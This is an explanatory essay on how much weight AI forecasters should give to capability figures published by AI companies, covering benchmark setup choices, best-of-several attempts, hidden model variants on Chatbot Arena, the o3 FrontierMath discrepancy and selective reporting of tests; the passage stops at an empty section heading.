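# How much weight forecasters should give to AI capability figures reported by companies

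## What companies report about AI progress and how forecasters use it

AI forecasters try to put dates and probabilities on what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do. They work from capability metrics, which are numbers that measure how well a system performs a task or how much difference it makes when people use it. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of test problems that a system solves. An error rate is the frequency of mistakes, such as the number of wrong words per hundred in a transcript. A crash rate is the number of collisions a fleet has divided by the miles it drove, and a time-saving metric is a comparison of how long a job takes with and without the system.

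Most of the AI capability figures that forecasters use come from the firms that build and sell the systems. A *company figure* is a measure of an AI system's ability or effect published by a firm that gains commercially from a good result. Forecasters could hardly work without company figures, but it is hard to decide how far each one should move a forecast, given who produced it.

### Why companies produce most of the numbers

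According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produce over 90% of notable AI models, and the makers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that a new capability probably exists first inside the company that developed it. Until release, outsiders can measure it only if the company grants access.

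Companies also hold the usage data, such as how long customers take to correct an output, how many miles a car drives with nobody at the wheel, and how much machine-written code engineers keep. They also have the computing budget to run expensive evaluations. The price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen dramatically, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a benchmark has stayed level or risen. For some models, a single evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, costs thousands of dollars, and the paper describes such costs as prohibitive for independent and academic testers. Private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis have filled part of the gap, but they publish only some of the data they collect.

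Capability figures affect more than a company's sales. Customers compare models by their scores, but investors also value a company, whether private or listed, partly on whether it seems to lead. A record score helps with hiring, because engineers like to work at the front of the field. Legislators and regulators read the same figures when they decide what to restrict, so for that audience a company may prefer a low number to a high one.

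OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological weapon may be a case of the downward push. OpenAI divided the task into five stages, tested each as a separate hypothesis with a significance threshold five times as strict as a single test would need, and reported no significant effect. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan objects that the stages were parts of one task and that the gains were significant when added together. His account doesn't show that OpenAI chose the stricter threshold to get this result, and a cautious statistician might have chosen it too. Still, a forecaster who assumed that companies always exaggerate would have adjusted this result in the wrong direction.

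Sarma and colleagues also expect labs to be reluctant to disclose how much of their own research AI automates, a metric that matters a great deal to forecasters. Competition, regulation and reputation all give labs reasons to keep that number private. They add that outsiders who tried to infer it from indirect signals would produce far worse estimates, so a company's biased figure may still be the best one available.

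### How far outsiders can check a figure

Company figures differ in how much of the work an outsider can repeat.

- A *rerunnable figure* is one that outsiders can reproduce because both the test and the system are available to them, such as OpenAI's score for GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the research group Epoch AI also tested the model.
- A *partly checkable figure* is one that outsiders can test against official records or released data, while some inputs still come from the company. The crash rate of Waymo's driverless taxis is an example: regulators require the crash reports, but Waymo supplies the mileage voluntarily, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).
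- A *company-only figure* comes from data or systems that no outsider can examine, such as Time to Edit, the average time per word that professionals spend correcting machine translations, which the translation firm Translated computed from its own production records for *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*.

The strongest check is an *independent rerun*, in which someone without a stake in the result runs the same test on the same system. These grades describe what outsiders could do to check a figure, so a rerunnable figure may still be wrong if nobody has rerun the test, even though a company-only figure may be exact. A figure's grade can also change. When a lab announces a score for an unreleased model, the score is company-only, but it becomes rerunnable once the model is released if outsiders can get the test.

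### Three uses in forecasting

One survey shows most of the ways forecasters use such figures. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports predictions that 421 people made between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about the state of AI at the end of 2025. The questions covered benchmark scores, OpenAI's ratings of its own models' dangers, company revenues and public concern.

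Forecasters use company reports to establish the current score, which is the starting point for predicting next year's. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model it had not yet released. The announcement raised the best known score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. That already exceeded the median prediction for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered later predicted much higher scores.

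Forecasters had reasons to be cautious about the 24%. The organisers marked it as unconfirmed because they were unsure what the run had cost. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark from Epoch AI, and had access to the problems and solutions except for 50 that were held back. But anyone who had dismissed the o3 announcement as marketing would have started 2025 from 2%. The final score for the year was 40.7%, against a median forecast of 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

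SWE-bench Verified shows the opposite risk. o3 raised the best listed score from 55% to 71.7%, but Binksmith and colleagues later declined to count that result because o3 had made five attempts at each problem and only the best one counted. A working engineer does not normally have the hidden tests needed to identify the best attempt. The median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the actual result was 80.9%. Some respondents with high forecasts reasoned from a starting score of 72%, but others reasoned from 55%, so the inflated starting score can explain only part of the overshoot.

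A starting level can mislead forecasters because it is out of date. The survey put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the total was about $6.4 billion by that December. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual total was $30.4 billion. A more recent starting level would have closed only a little of that gap, since tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion.

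A forecaster who has two or more figures from different dates can estimate a growth rate and extrapolate it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this in mid-2026 with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It used two figures from surveys of Anthropic's employees, 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times. The group tracks the gain over unaided work, which is uplift minus 1. That gain rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months.

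The group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues. He also put present uplift at 2, half what the employees reported. His simple model places the milestone at an uplift of 20, the point where a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Going from 2 to 20 takes a little over four doublings of the gain, which is about 21 months if each doubling takes five months and under nine if each takes two. His forecast therefore depends mostly on how he treats two figures that come only from the company.

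The AI Futures Project grants that employees probably overestimate their speedup, but their guesses can still be informative about its growth rate unless the overestimate has been growing, because a steady bias should largely cancel out. This only works if the guesses are collected and summarized the same way each time. The two figures here are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one is a median among employees chosen for being the top 30 users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean from another survey.

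Company figures also enter trends less visibly through the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale for comparing models across years. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 tests behind the index. Epoch runs 13 itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and takes results for the other 14, mostly older language tests, from developers' own reports. The AI Futures Project uses the index in its model, so its forecasts depend indirectly on some company figures.

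Forecasters can build trends from independent evaluations instead of company reports. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new models' results on METR's "time horizon" measure as one reason Kokotajlo's median date for the same coding milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR is an independent evaluator, and its measure estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

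**Settling a question.** A forecasting question needs a rule for deciding the answer, and the rule often relies on a company's own report. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would report an AI system as reaching a given risk rating for each of four kinds of danger. OpenAI rewrote its rating scheme in April 2025 and dropped persuasion from it, so the organisers had to void the persuasion question. They also expected to void the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because OpenAI now tracked those differently, but it resolved as Yes in the final scoring. The median respondent had given that outcome a 30% chance.

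### What a company will report and what its system can do

A question worded that way is about what a company publishes. Publication depends partly on the system's ability, but the company must also run the test, decide to release the result and keep using the category. A forecaster can therefore judge the technology correctly and still mispredict what the company reports.

Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 62%, but the actual best score was 82%. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found that many respondents expected labs to withhold good results, since a high score would suggest skill at cyberattacks and attract scrutiny. These respondents overestimated labs' reluctance to publish. Others failed to extend the existing trend. The organisers had also told respondents that the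 best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The 20-point miss therefore reflects mistakes about both disclosure and ability, and forecasters can't tell from the final score alone how much each contributed.

Question writers can avoid some of the problems with company-reported figures by naming an outside evaluator. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the longest software tasks that a model would complete with 80% success on METR's measure. The medians for the end of 2026 fell between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR has no product whose sales depend on the result, but it relies on companies for access to unreleased models.

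### How far one announcement should move a forecast

Some of the uncertainty in any score comes from chance. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the average score over many repetitions of the test. For a share *p* of *n* independent questions answered correctly, it is roughly the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the best score would be at least that high. A reader's comment beneath the post gives the result as 5 problems out of 15, which makes the standard error about 12 percentage points. Epoch's standard error for GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond is 2.2 points, so the 1.2-point gap between Epoch's result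 and OpenAI's could easily be due to chance.

The standard error measures only chance variation, so it does not grow when a company publishes only its best results. The forecaster needs another tool to account for the company's incentives. A *prior* is the probability that a forecaster gives a claim before seeing the new report. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

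Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a new system can do a certain job reliably in ordinary use, and the company then announces that it can. If the claim is true, there is a 95% chance that the company would announce it. If the claim is false, there is still a 60% chance, because the company might rely on a favourable trial or a generous definition of "reliably". In 100 such cases, the claim would be true in 30, leading to 28.5 announcements, and false in 70, leading to 42. So 28.5 of the 70.5 announcements would be true, or about 40%.

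The same calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or 1.58. Multiplying them gives 0.68, which is again a probability of about 40%. Even if nobody lied, the forecaster moves only ten points, because the announcement was likely either way.

This result depends mostly on the 0.60 chance that a false claim would still produce the announcement. If that chance were only 0.10, perhaps because the company expected outsiders to rerun the test within days, the same announcement would raise the forecaster's probability from 30% to 80%. The breadth of the claim also matters. Chan judged in 2024 that companies' specific statements about benchmark scores are almost always correct, while their headline claims often mislead. An announcement that a model scored 86.8% on a named test is therefore strong evidence that it did, but much weaker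 evidence for the "near-human" comprehension claimed in the same press release.

The lack of an expected announcement is also evidence under the same assumptions. A company would not announce a true claim with probability 0.05 and a false one with probability 0.40, so if the expected date passes without an announcement, the forecaster should lower the probability that the claim is true from 30% to about 5%.

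## Company scores on public tests: settings, hidden attempts and independent reruns

Outsiders can rerun many of the public tests on which companies report scores, but two careful testers can still get results several points apart for the same model. When a company's score is higher than an outsider's, a forecaster has to work out whether the company overstated the model's ability, the outsider understated it, or they measured different things.

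### From the model to the headline

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest tests to run. It has 198 multiple-choice science questions, so the tester only has to write instructions for the model and choose a few settings. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running it and found that each used a differently worded prompt. The default temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, was 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, those differences could have been due to chance, and Epoch saw a similar spread when it repeated an identical setup.

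A developer who tries several prompts and reports only the best score gains a little from chance variation between prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found this pattern among embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare it. For most of the models, the reported score was higher than the median score the researchers got from a range of plausible prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking", though it may be innocent, since a developer may simply report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

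When a model acts as an agent, its score depends more on the scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch found that switching scaffolds moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Companies can tune a scaffold to their own model, while an outsider comparing many models usually runs them all in a standard one. The company's score is therefore a better guide to what the best product can do, and the outsider's is a better guide to which model is stronger.

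The number of attempts can move a score further. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 30% chance per attempt therefore has an 83% chance of solving the problem at least once in five attempts. The gain over a whole test is smaller, because models tend to fail the same problems repeatedly. o3's inflated SWE-bench result came from counting the best of five attempts. Majority voting, in which the model answers many times and the tester scores its most common answer, is easier to defend because customers can do the same if they pay for the extra attempts.

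Companies can also let a model reason for longer about each problem, which costs more and often raises the score. They also decide which problems count. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because it had infrastructure trouble with the other 23. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score 67% if those 23 counted as failures.

Many of the technical faults that Epoch found would lower an outsider's score. Outsiders often reach open models through hosting companies, some of which cut answers short or returned error messages that the tester had to mark as wrong. In one case the setting for reasoning effort never reached the host, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between interfaces on tau-bench, a test in which a model serves simulated customers. Hosts had more trouble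 with new models than with established ones, so outside scores may be least reliable just after a launch, when forecasters most want them.

Headlines usually include a comparison with rivals, and the company chooses how to make it. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 randomly sampled technical reports on models whose parameters anyone can download. Developers reran the rival models under one setup for only 8 of the reports, and copied comparison scores from elsewhere for 22. A company that tunes the setup for its own model and copies its rivals' scores can show a lead that comes partly from the tuning.

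Comparison scores can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's launch post for its model Astra on 3 September 2026. A score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% in under three hours and was 83% the next day. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, had risen from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to 99.99%. OpenAI said such changes between draft and final version are normal, and the test's creator got 99.9% in its own assessment under a particular setup. The Astra change is tiny, but a forecaster who copied the first Fable score would have been almost five points above the next day's figure.

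Outsiders could adjust for most of these choices if companies published them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. For the 180 pairs of model and test that had both a developer's report and an outsider's, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some companies may have published settings in places that the collection missed, but a forecaster who relies on public databases will rarely know how a company got its score.

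### How far company scores differ from outside ones

Outside checks are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and test in their collection had a score from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That comparison doesn't account for chance variation or show whether companies reported the higher scores.

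In a more controlled comparison on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers and checked the reported score against its own.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
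| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The data rule out large exaggeration on this test but are too noisy to rule out small exaggeration. At the usual 5% level, a gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for Opus 4.1. If every company had inflated its score by 2 points and the standard error were 2.7 points, Epoch would find a significant gap for any one model only about 11% of the time, and there would be a 38% chance that it found none across all eight models.

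The gaps in the table average +0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1 if the errors are independent, so the 95% range runs from roughly −1.2 to +2.5. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. Without that row, the mean is +1.1 and the range runs from −0.9 to +3.1. Both ranges include an average bias of zero or 2 points but exclude one of 5.

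The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reached a similar result for a newer model in May 2026. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond, which it used to confirm that it had set the model up correctly. But V4 scored better on DeepSeek's own set of evaluations than on CAISI's, according to the copy of the findings at Hacker News' *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*. An individual score can therefore be reproducible even when a company's results as a whole overstate the model's capability, in part because companies choose which tests to report.

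The Chinese developer Z.ai placed the ability of its model GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, but measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it had written itself. Writing new questions avoids contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data. Rerunning the old questions would reproduce any advantage the model got from leaked ones.

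A broader comparison, Sam Donahue's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), found a much larger gap than Epoch did. The project, part of the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, matched companies' scores with outside scores for 194 model-test pairs across 15 tests. The companies' scores were higher by 5.0 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers.

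SPAR's *How We Built This* describes how Donahue used a language model to match the names of models and tests across three databases, then discarded pairs that turned out to involve different models or different versions of a test. He graded the remaining pairs by how well the testing methods matched. To keep data-entry errors out of the results, he put pairs in a separate category if their gap was more than three standard deviations from the average for that test. His own audit listed 27 methodological problems. The serious ones include a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of variant, rough rules for putting scores on a common scale, and an arbitrary cutoff for outliers.

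I suspect a good part of the 5-point gap comes from differences in setup. Donahue could confirm that two testers had used the same method only where both had published it. Otherwise he relied on a language model's judgement, which must often have been a guess, given how few settings Reuel and colleagues found in developers' records. Artificial Analysis, the main outside source, also tests every model with a standard setup, which would give lower scores than a company's tuned setup even if the company had been scrupulous.

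The gaps also vary widely around the average. If the confidence interval treats the 194 pairs as independent, its width implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The project describes the distribution as skewed towards large positive gaps, so a minority of pairs may account for much of the average. Its methodology page presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as "typical", which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 5.0 unless most gaps are small and a few are very large. Some secondary figures also differ between the project's pages. For example, the p-value for the US–China comparison is 0.29 on the home page but 0.13 in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026).

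So 5 points is a reasonable estimate of how far a company's score will exceed a standardised outside score, averaged over many tests, but a poor estimate of reporting bias, because nobody has shown that the outside score is the true one. Epoch's data suggest that the bias is probably under 3 points on a simple test like GPQA Diamond, where the setup matters less.

### What happened to o3 on FrontierMath

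The best-known discrepancy is much larger than either average. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the newly released version of o3 and got about 10%. If each test used 200 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points, so chance can't plausibly explain a 15-point gap.

The two runs differed in at least three ways:

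- **The model.** Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general, as Candid.Technology reported. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. That makes it unlikely that the drop was peculiar to FrontierMath.
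- **The computing budget.** OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". A news report carried by BusinessGhana describes the 25% as a likely upper bound, from a version with more computing behind it than the one on sale.
- **The problems.** Epoch used an updated version of FrontierMath, so the two runs did not cover the same set.

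Epoch's test used a different model, different problems and a different budget, so it can't show how much each change contributed to the difference in scores. Separating their effects would require running the December model on the new problems with an ordinary budget, and only OpenAI had that model. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the test behind the 25% figure when the company announced it, and the later release of a different o3 didn't change that.

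OpenAI's access to most of the solutions is another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch needed the company's permission to reveal its involvement. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the sponsorship but not OpenAI's access. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch was still finalising the 50 held-back problems when it published this explanation, so they were not ready to serve as a safeguard when OpenAI announced the 25% score.

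Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, point out that only a verbal agreement kept OpenAI from training on the problems. I think they go too far when they argue that such a deal invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation. Epoch remained free to test any model and publish the results, and it published a score less than half the one reported by OpenAI, its sponsor. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Still, readers of the December announcement could not properly weigh the risk of contamination, because they did not know who held the solutions.

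The right correction depends on the question. A forecaster predicting what paying customers could do with o3 in April 2025 should have used 10%. Crouse reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that o4-mini, a smaller model OpenAI released at the same time, scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch's test. The announced 25% was still a better starting point than either model's score for predicting the year's best score.

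The bigger mistake may have been misinterpreting the 25% score. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office recalls being alarmed by the announcement. Epoch's lead mathematician told the writer that he was shocked too, and that he now expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The writer later decided that both had overreacted, because o3-mini, a small model already available to the public, scored 20%. Either small models had become remarkably good at mathematics, or a fifth of the problems were easier than people had assumed.

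### Llama 4 and private testing on Chatbot Arena

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, which creates a selection effect even if it runs every test correctly.

The clearest evidence of hidden attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a rating for each model. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of head-to-head votes, and a lead of 17 means about 52%. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified private models by collecting votes from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including the separate leaderboard for vision models brings Meta's total to 43. Companies did not have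 to publish the scores of variants they abandoned.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to the Arena about how seldom its model appeared, so they have a motive to find fault. But they also ran experiments that others can judge. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the Arena, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

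LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so there's no evidence that they differed. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because publishing the higher of two scores inflates the result even when they differ only by chance, and overlapping intervals are expected in that case. The intervals were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 10 or 11 points for each copy. Publishing the higher of two such scores adds about 6 points on average.

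In discussing their simulations, Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena's stronger objection was that such numbers depend on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as the published model collects new votes.

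Much of this dispute is about what counts as inflation. The variants in the simulation can differ in true quality, so some of the gain comes from finding a better model. LMArena considers that part a benefit of private testing, and its 11-point figure includes only the gain from luck. Both sides' figures can be correct for what they measure, but a better variant's higher score may still mislead if "better" means only that Arena voters like its style. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply skipped the central issue, which was that companies could try dozens of models and leave the losing scores unpublished.

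LMArena also denied that the policy was secret, noting that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. It said any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and promised to state this more clearly. If a company tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena would label the winner's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the luck from a score, but readers still can't tell from them how many variants failed.

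Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 team had used different models for different tests to get better results, and that the results "were fudged a little bit". If so, there may be no single model that matches all of the published scores. Epoch's rerun of Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond is only weak evidence of a problem, because the gap of 2.8 points, though the largest positive one in the table, is exactly one standard error.

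### How much a company gains by picking its best attempt

Statisticians can calculate how much luck to expect in the best of several scores. Suppose that a company tests *k* variants of equal ability and that each score has a chance error with standard deviation σ. The errors are partly shared, because the variants have a common origin and answer the same questions. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then a fraction ρ of the variance raises or lowers all the scores together, so choosing between variants gains nothing from it. Each variant's separate luck has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). The expected inflation is therefore

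σ × √(1 − ρ) × *E*(*k*),

where *E*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The table gives the inflation in percentage points when σ is 2, which is about Epoch's lowest standard error on GPQA Diamond.

| Variants tested | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.56 | ρ = 0.90 |
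|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Going from one variant to ten adds more inflation than going from ten to a hundred, so a forecaster doesn't need to know exactly how many variants the company tried. The correlation between the variants' scores (ρ) matters just as much. With 27 variants, an increase in ρ from 0 to 0.90 cuts the inflation by two thirds.

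The formula also helps with the Arena dispute. LMArena's gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies independent random variation with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, too large for luck alone with that many votes.

An independent rerun won't necessarily remove this inflation. Some of the luck in a score comes from randomness in the model's answers, and that part disappears when someone else runs the test. But some comes from the questions. If a company picked a variant because it happened to do well on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, that variant will have the same advantage when Epoch runs the same questions. Epoch's close agreement with the companies is good evidence that they reported their scores honestly, but little evidence of how many variants they tried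 first.

### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

Outsiders seldom know *k* or ρ for a real company, so they can't subtract the right amount. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask instead how many variants a company could have secretly tried before its lead over a rival stopped being good evidence that its model is better.

They begin with the lead divided by its standard error, which they call *z*. If the company tested only one model, *z* has to exceed 1.645 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Yang and Chen then assume the worst case, in which every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival, and calculate how often the best of *k* variants would lead by more than a margin *m* through luck:

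P(lead > *m*) = average over *G* of { 1 − [Φ((*m* − *G*)/√(1 − ρ))]ᵏ }.

Here *G* is the luck that all of the company's variants share when compared with the rival, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Scores are in units of their standard deviation. For a given *G*, the Φ term is the chance that one variant stays below the margin. Raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all of them do, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one exceeds the margin.

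The *sensitivity curve* shows the largest *k* that keeps this probability at 5% or less, for each assumed minimum correlation between the variants. For example, a value of 17 at a correlation of 0.56 means that the probability would stay at 5% or less with up to 17 hidden variants, if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the company tried.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranks models by their average score on six tests. They examined 394 cases in which a model ranked directly above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead failed the ordinary significance test even before any correction for hidden variants. The median *z* was 0.17, so a typical lead was about a sixth of its standard error. The three remaining leads passed, but the main version of the method supported none of them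 after correcting for 27 hidden variants. The method did not apply to one of the three because the assumed correlation was too low, and a cruder correction that assumes nothing about correlation still supported that lead.

The higher-ranked model may well be better in many of those 391 cases, but the scores can't show it. The audit compared only models next to each other in the ranking, whose scores are close almost by definition, so it gives no reason to doubt the difference between the top of the ranking and the middle. Uncertainty about the exact order matters little to a forecaster who wants to know how good the best models are, because neighbouring models have nearly the same scores. But which company will be in first place on a given date may depend on gaps that are mostly noise.

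The strength of the leaderboard's top claim can depend heavily on the correlation. The claim's *z* was 2.61, which is strong evidence if the provider tested only one model. At the correlations that Yang and Chen considered most useful as illustrations, the basic calculation supports the lead for up to 13 to 17 hidden variants. With 27, the lead would hold only if the correlation were at least 0.689, or 0.849 once they allowed for selection in the other estimated quantities. The lowest correlation within the 12 public model families that they measured was about 0.56, and the lowest in the most closely related family was 0.792.

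Estimates of the correlation depend heavily on the method. For five variants of one small model, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests, but only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores. The variants mostly agreed on the 14,042 questions in the larger test, MMLU, but much less on the 1,319 in the smaller one, GSM8K. Because the average weights both tests equally, GSM8K produced 91% of its chance variation. When the researchers treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the random units instead of its individual questions, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92. In the table above, going from 0.46 to 0.92 would cut the inflation with 27 variants from almost 3 points to just over 1.

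The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and nobody knows how many variants the providers on this leaderboard tried. The method's guarantee also covers only companies that fix their list of variants before seeing any scores. If developers use each result to build the next variant, the inflation could be larger. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask providers for the number of candidates they tested and a record of how they chose them before seeing the results. The alternative is to score the winning model again on questions that were not used to choose it.

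## Choosing which tests to report, and changing them

After testing its model, a company chooses which results to announce. This creates a selection effect like the one from choosing among model variants, but rerunning the tests is even less useful for detecting it. If a company publishes only the tests that suit its model, every score can be accurate, and outsiders will reproduce them all.

Suppose two companies' models are equally good on average over 20 tests, but the gap between them varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one company reports only the five tests that favor it most, it can expect to show an average lead of about 6 points, and a reader who checked those five scores would find them accurate.

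### Four ways to change what readers see

*Metric switching* means replacing, redefining or dropping a measure between one announcement and the next. It takes several forms, and a company can also change what it compares its model with:

- It can add a flattering test, perhaps one that it designed itself.
- It can drop a test on which the new model did badly. Readers will notice only if they compare the new announcement with the last one.
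- It can redefine a measure but keep the name, as Tesla did when it revised the method behind its crash rates.
- It can change the comparison model. A model that scores 70% is 10 points ahead of a predecessor on 60% and 4 points behind a rival on 74%, and the company can truthfully report either gap.

Some of these changes are harmless. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 and o3 on 477 of the 500 problems, and that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and later models on all 500. Epoch leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its computers. It calculated that leaving them out would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

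### What companies chose to report in 2025

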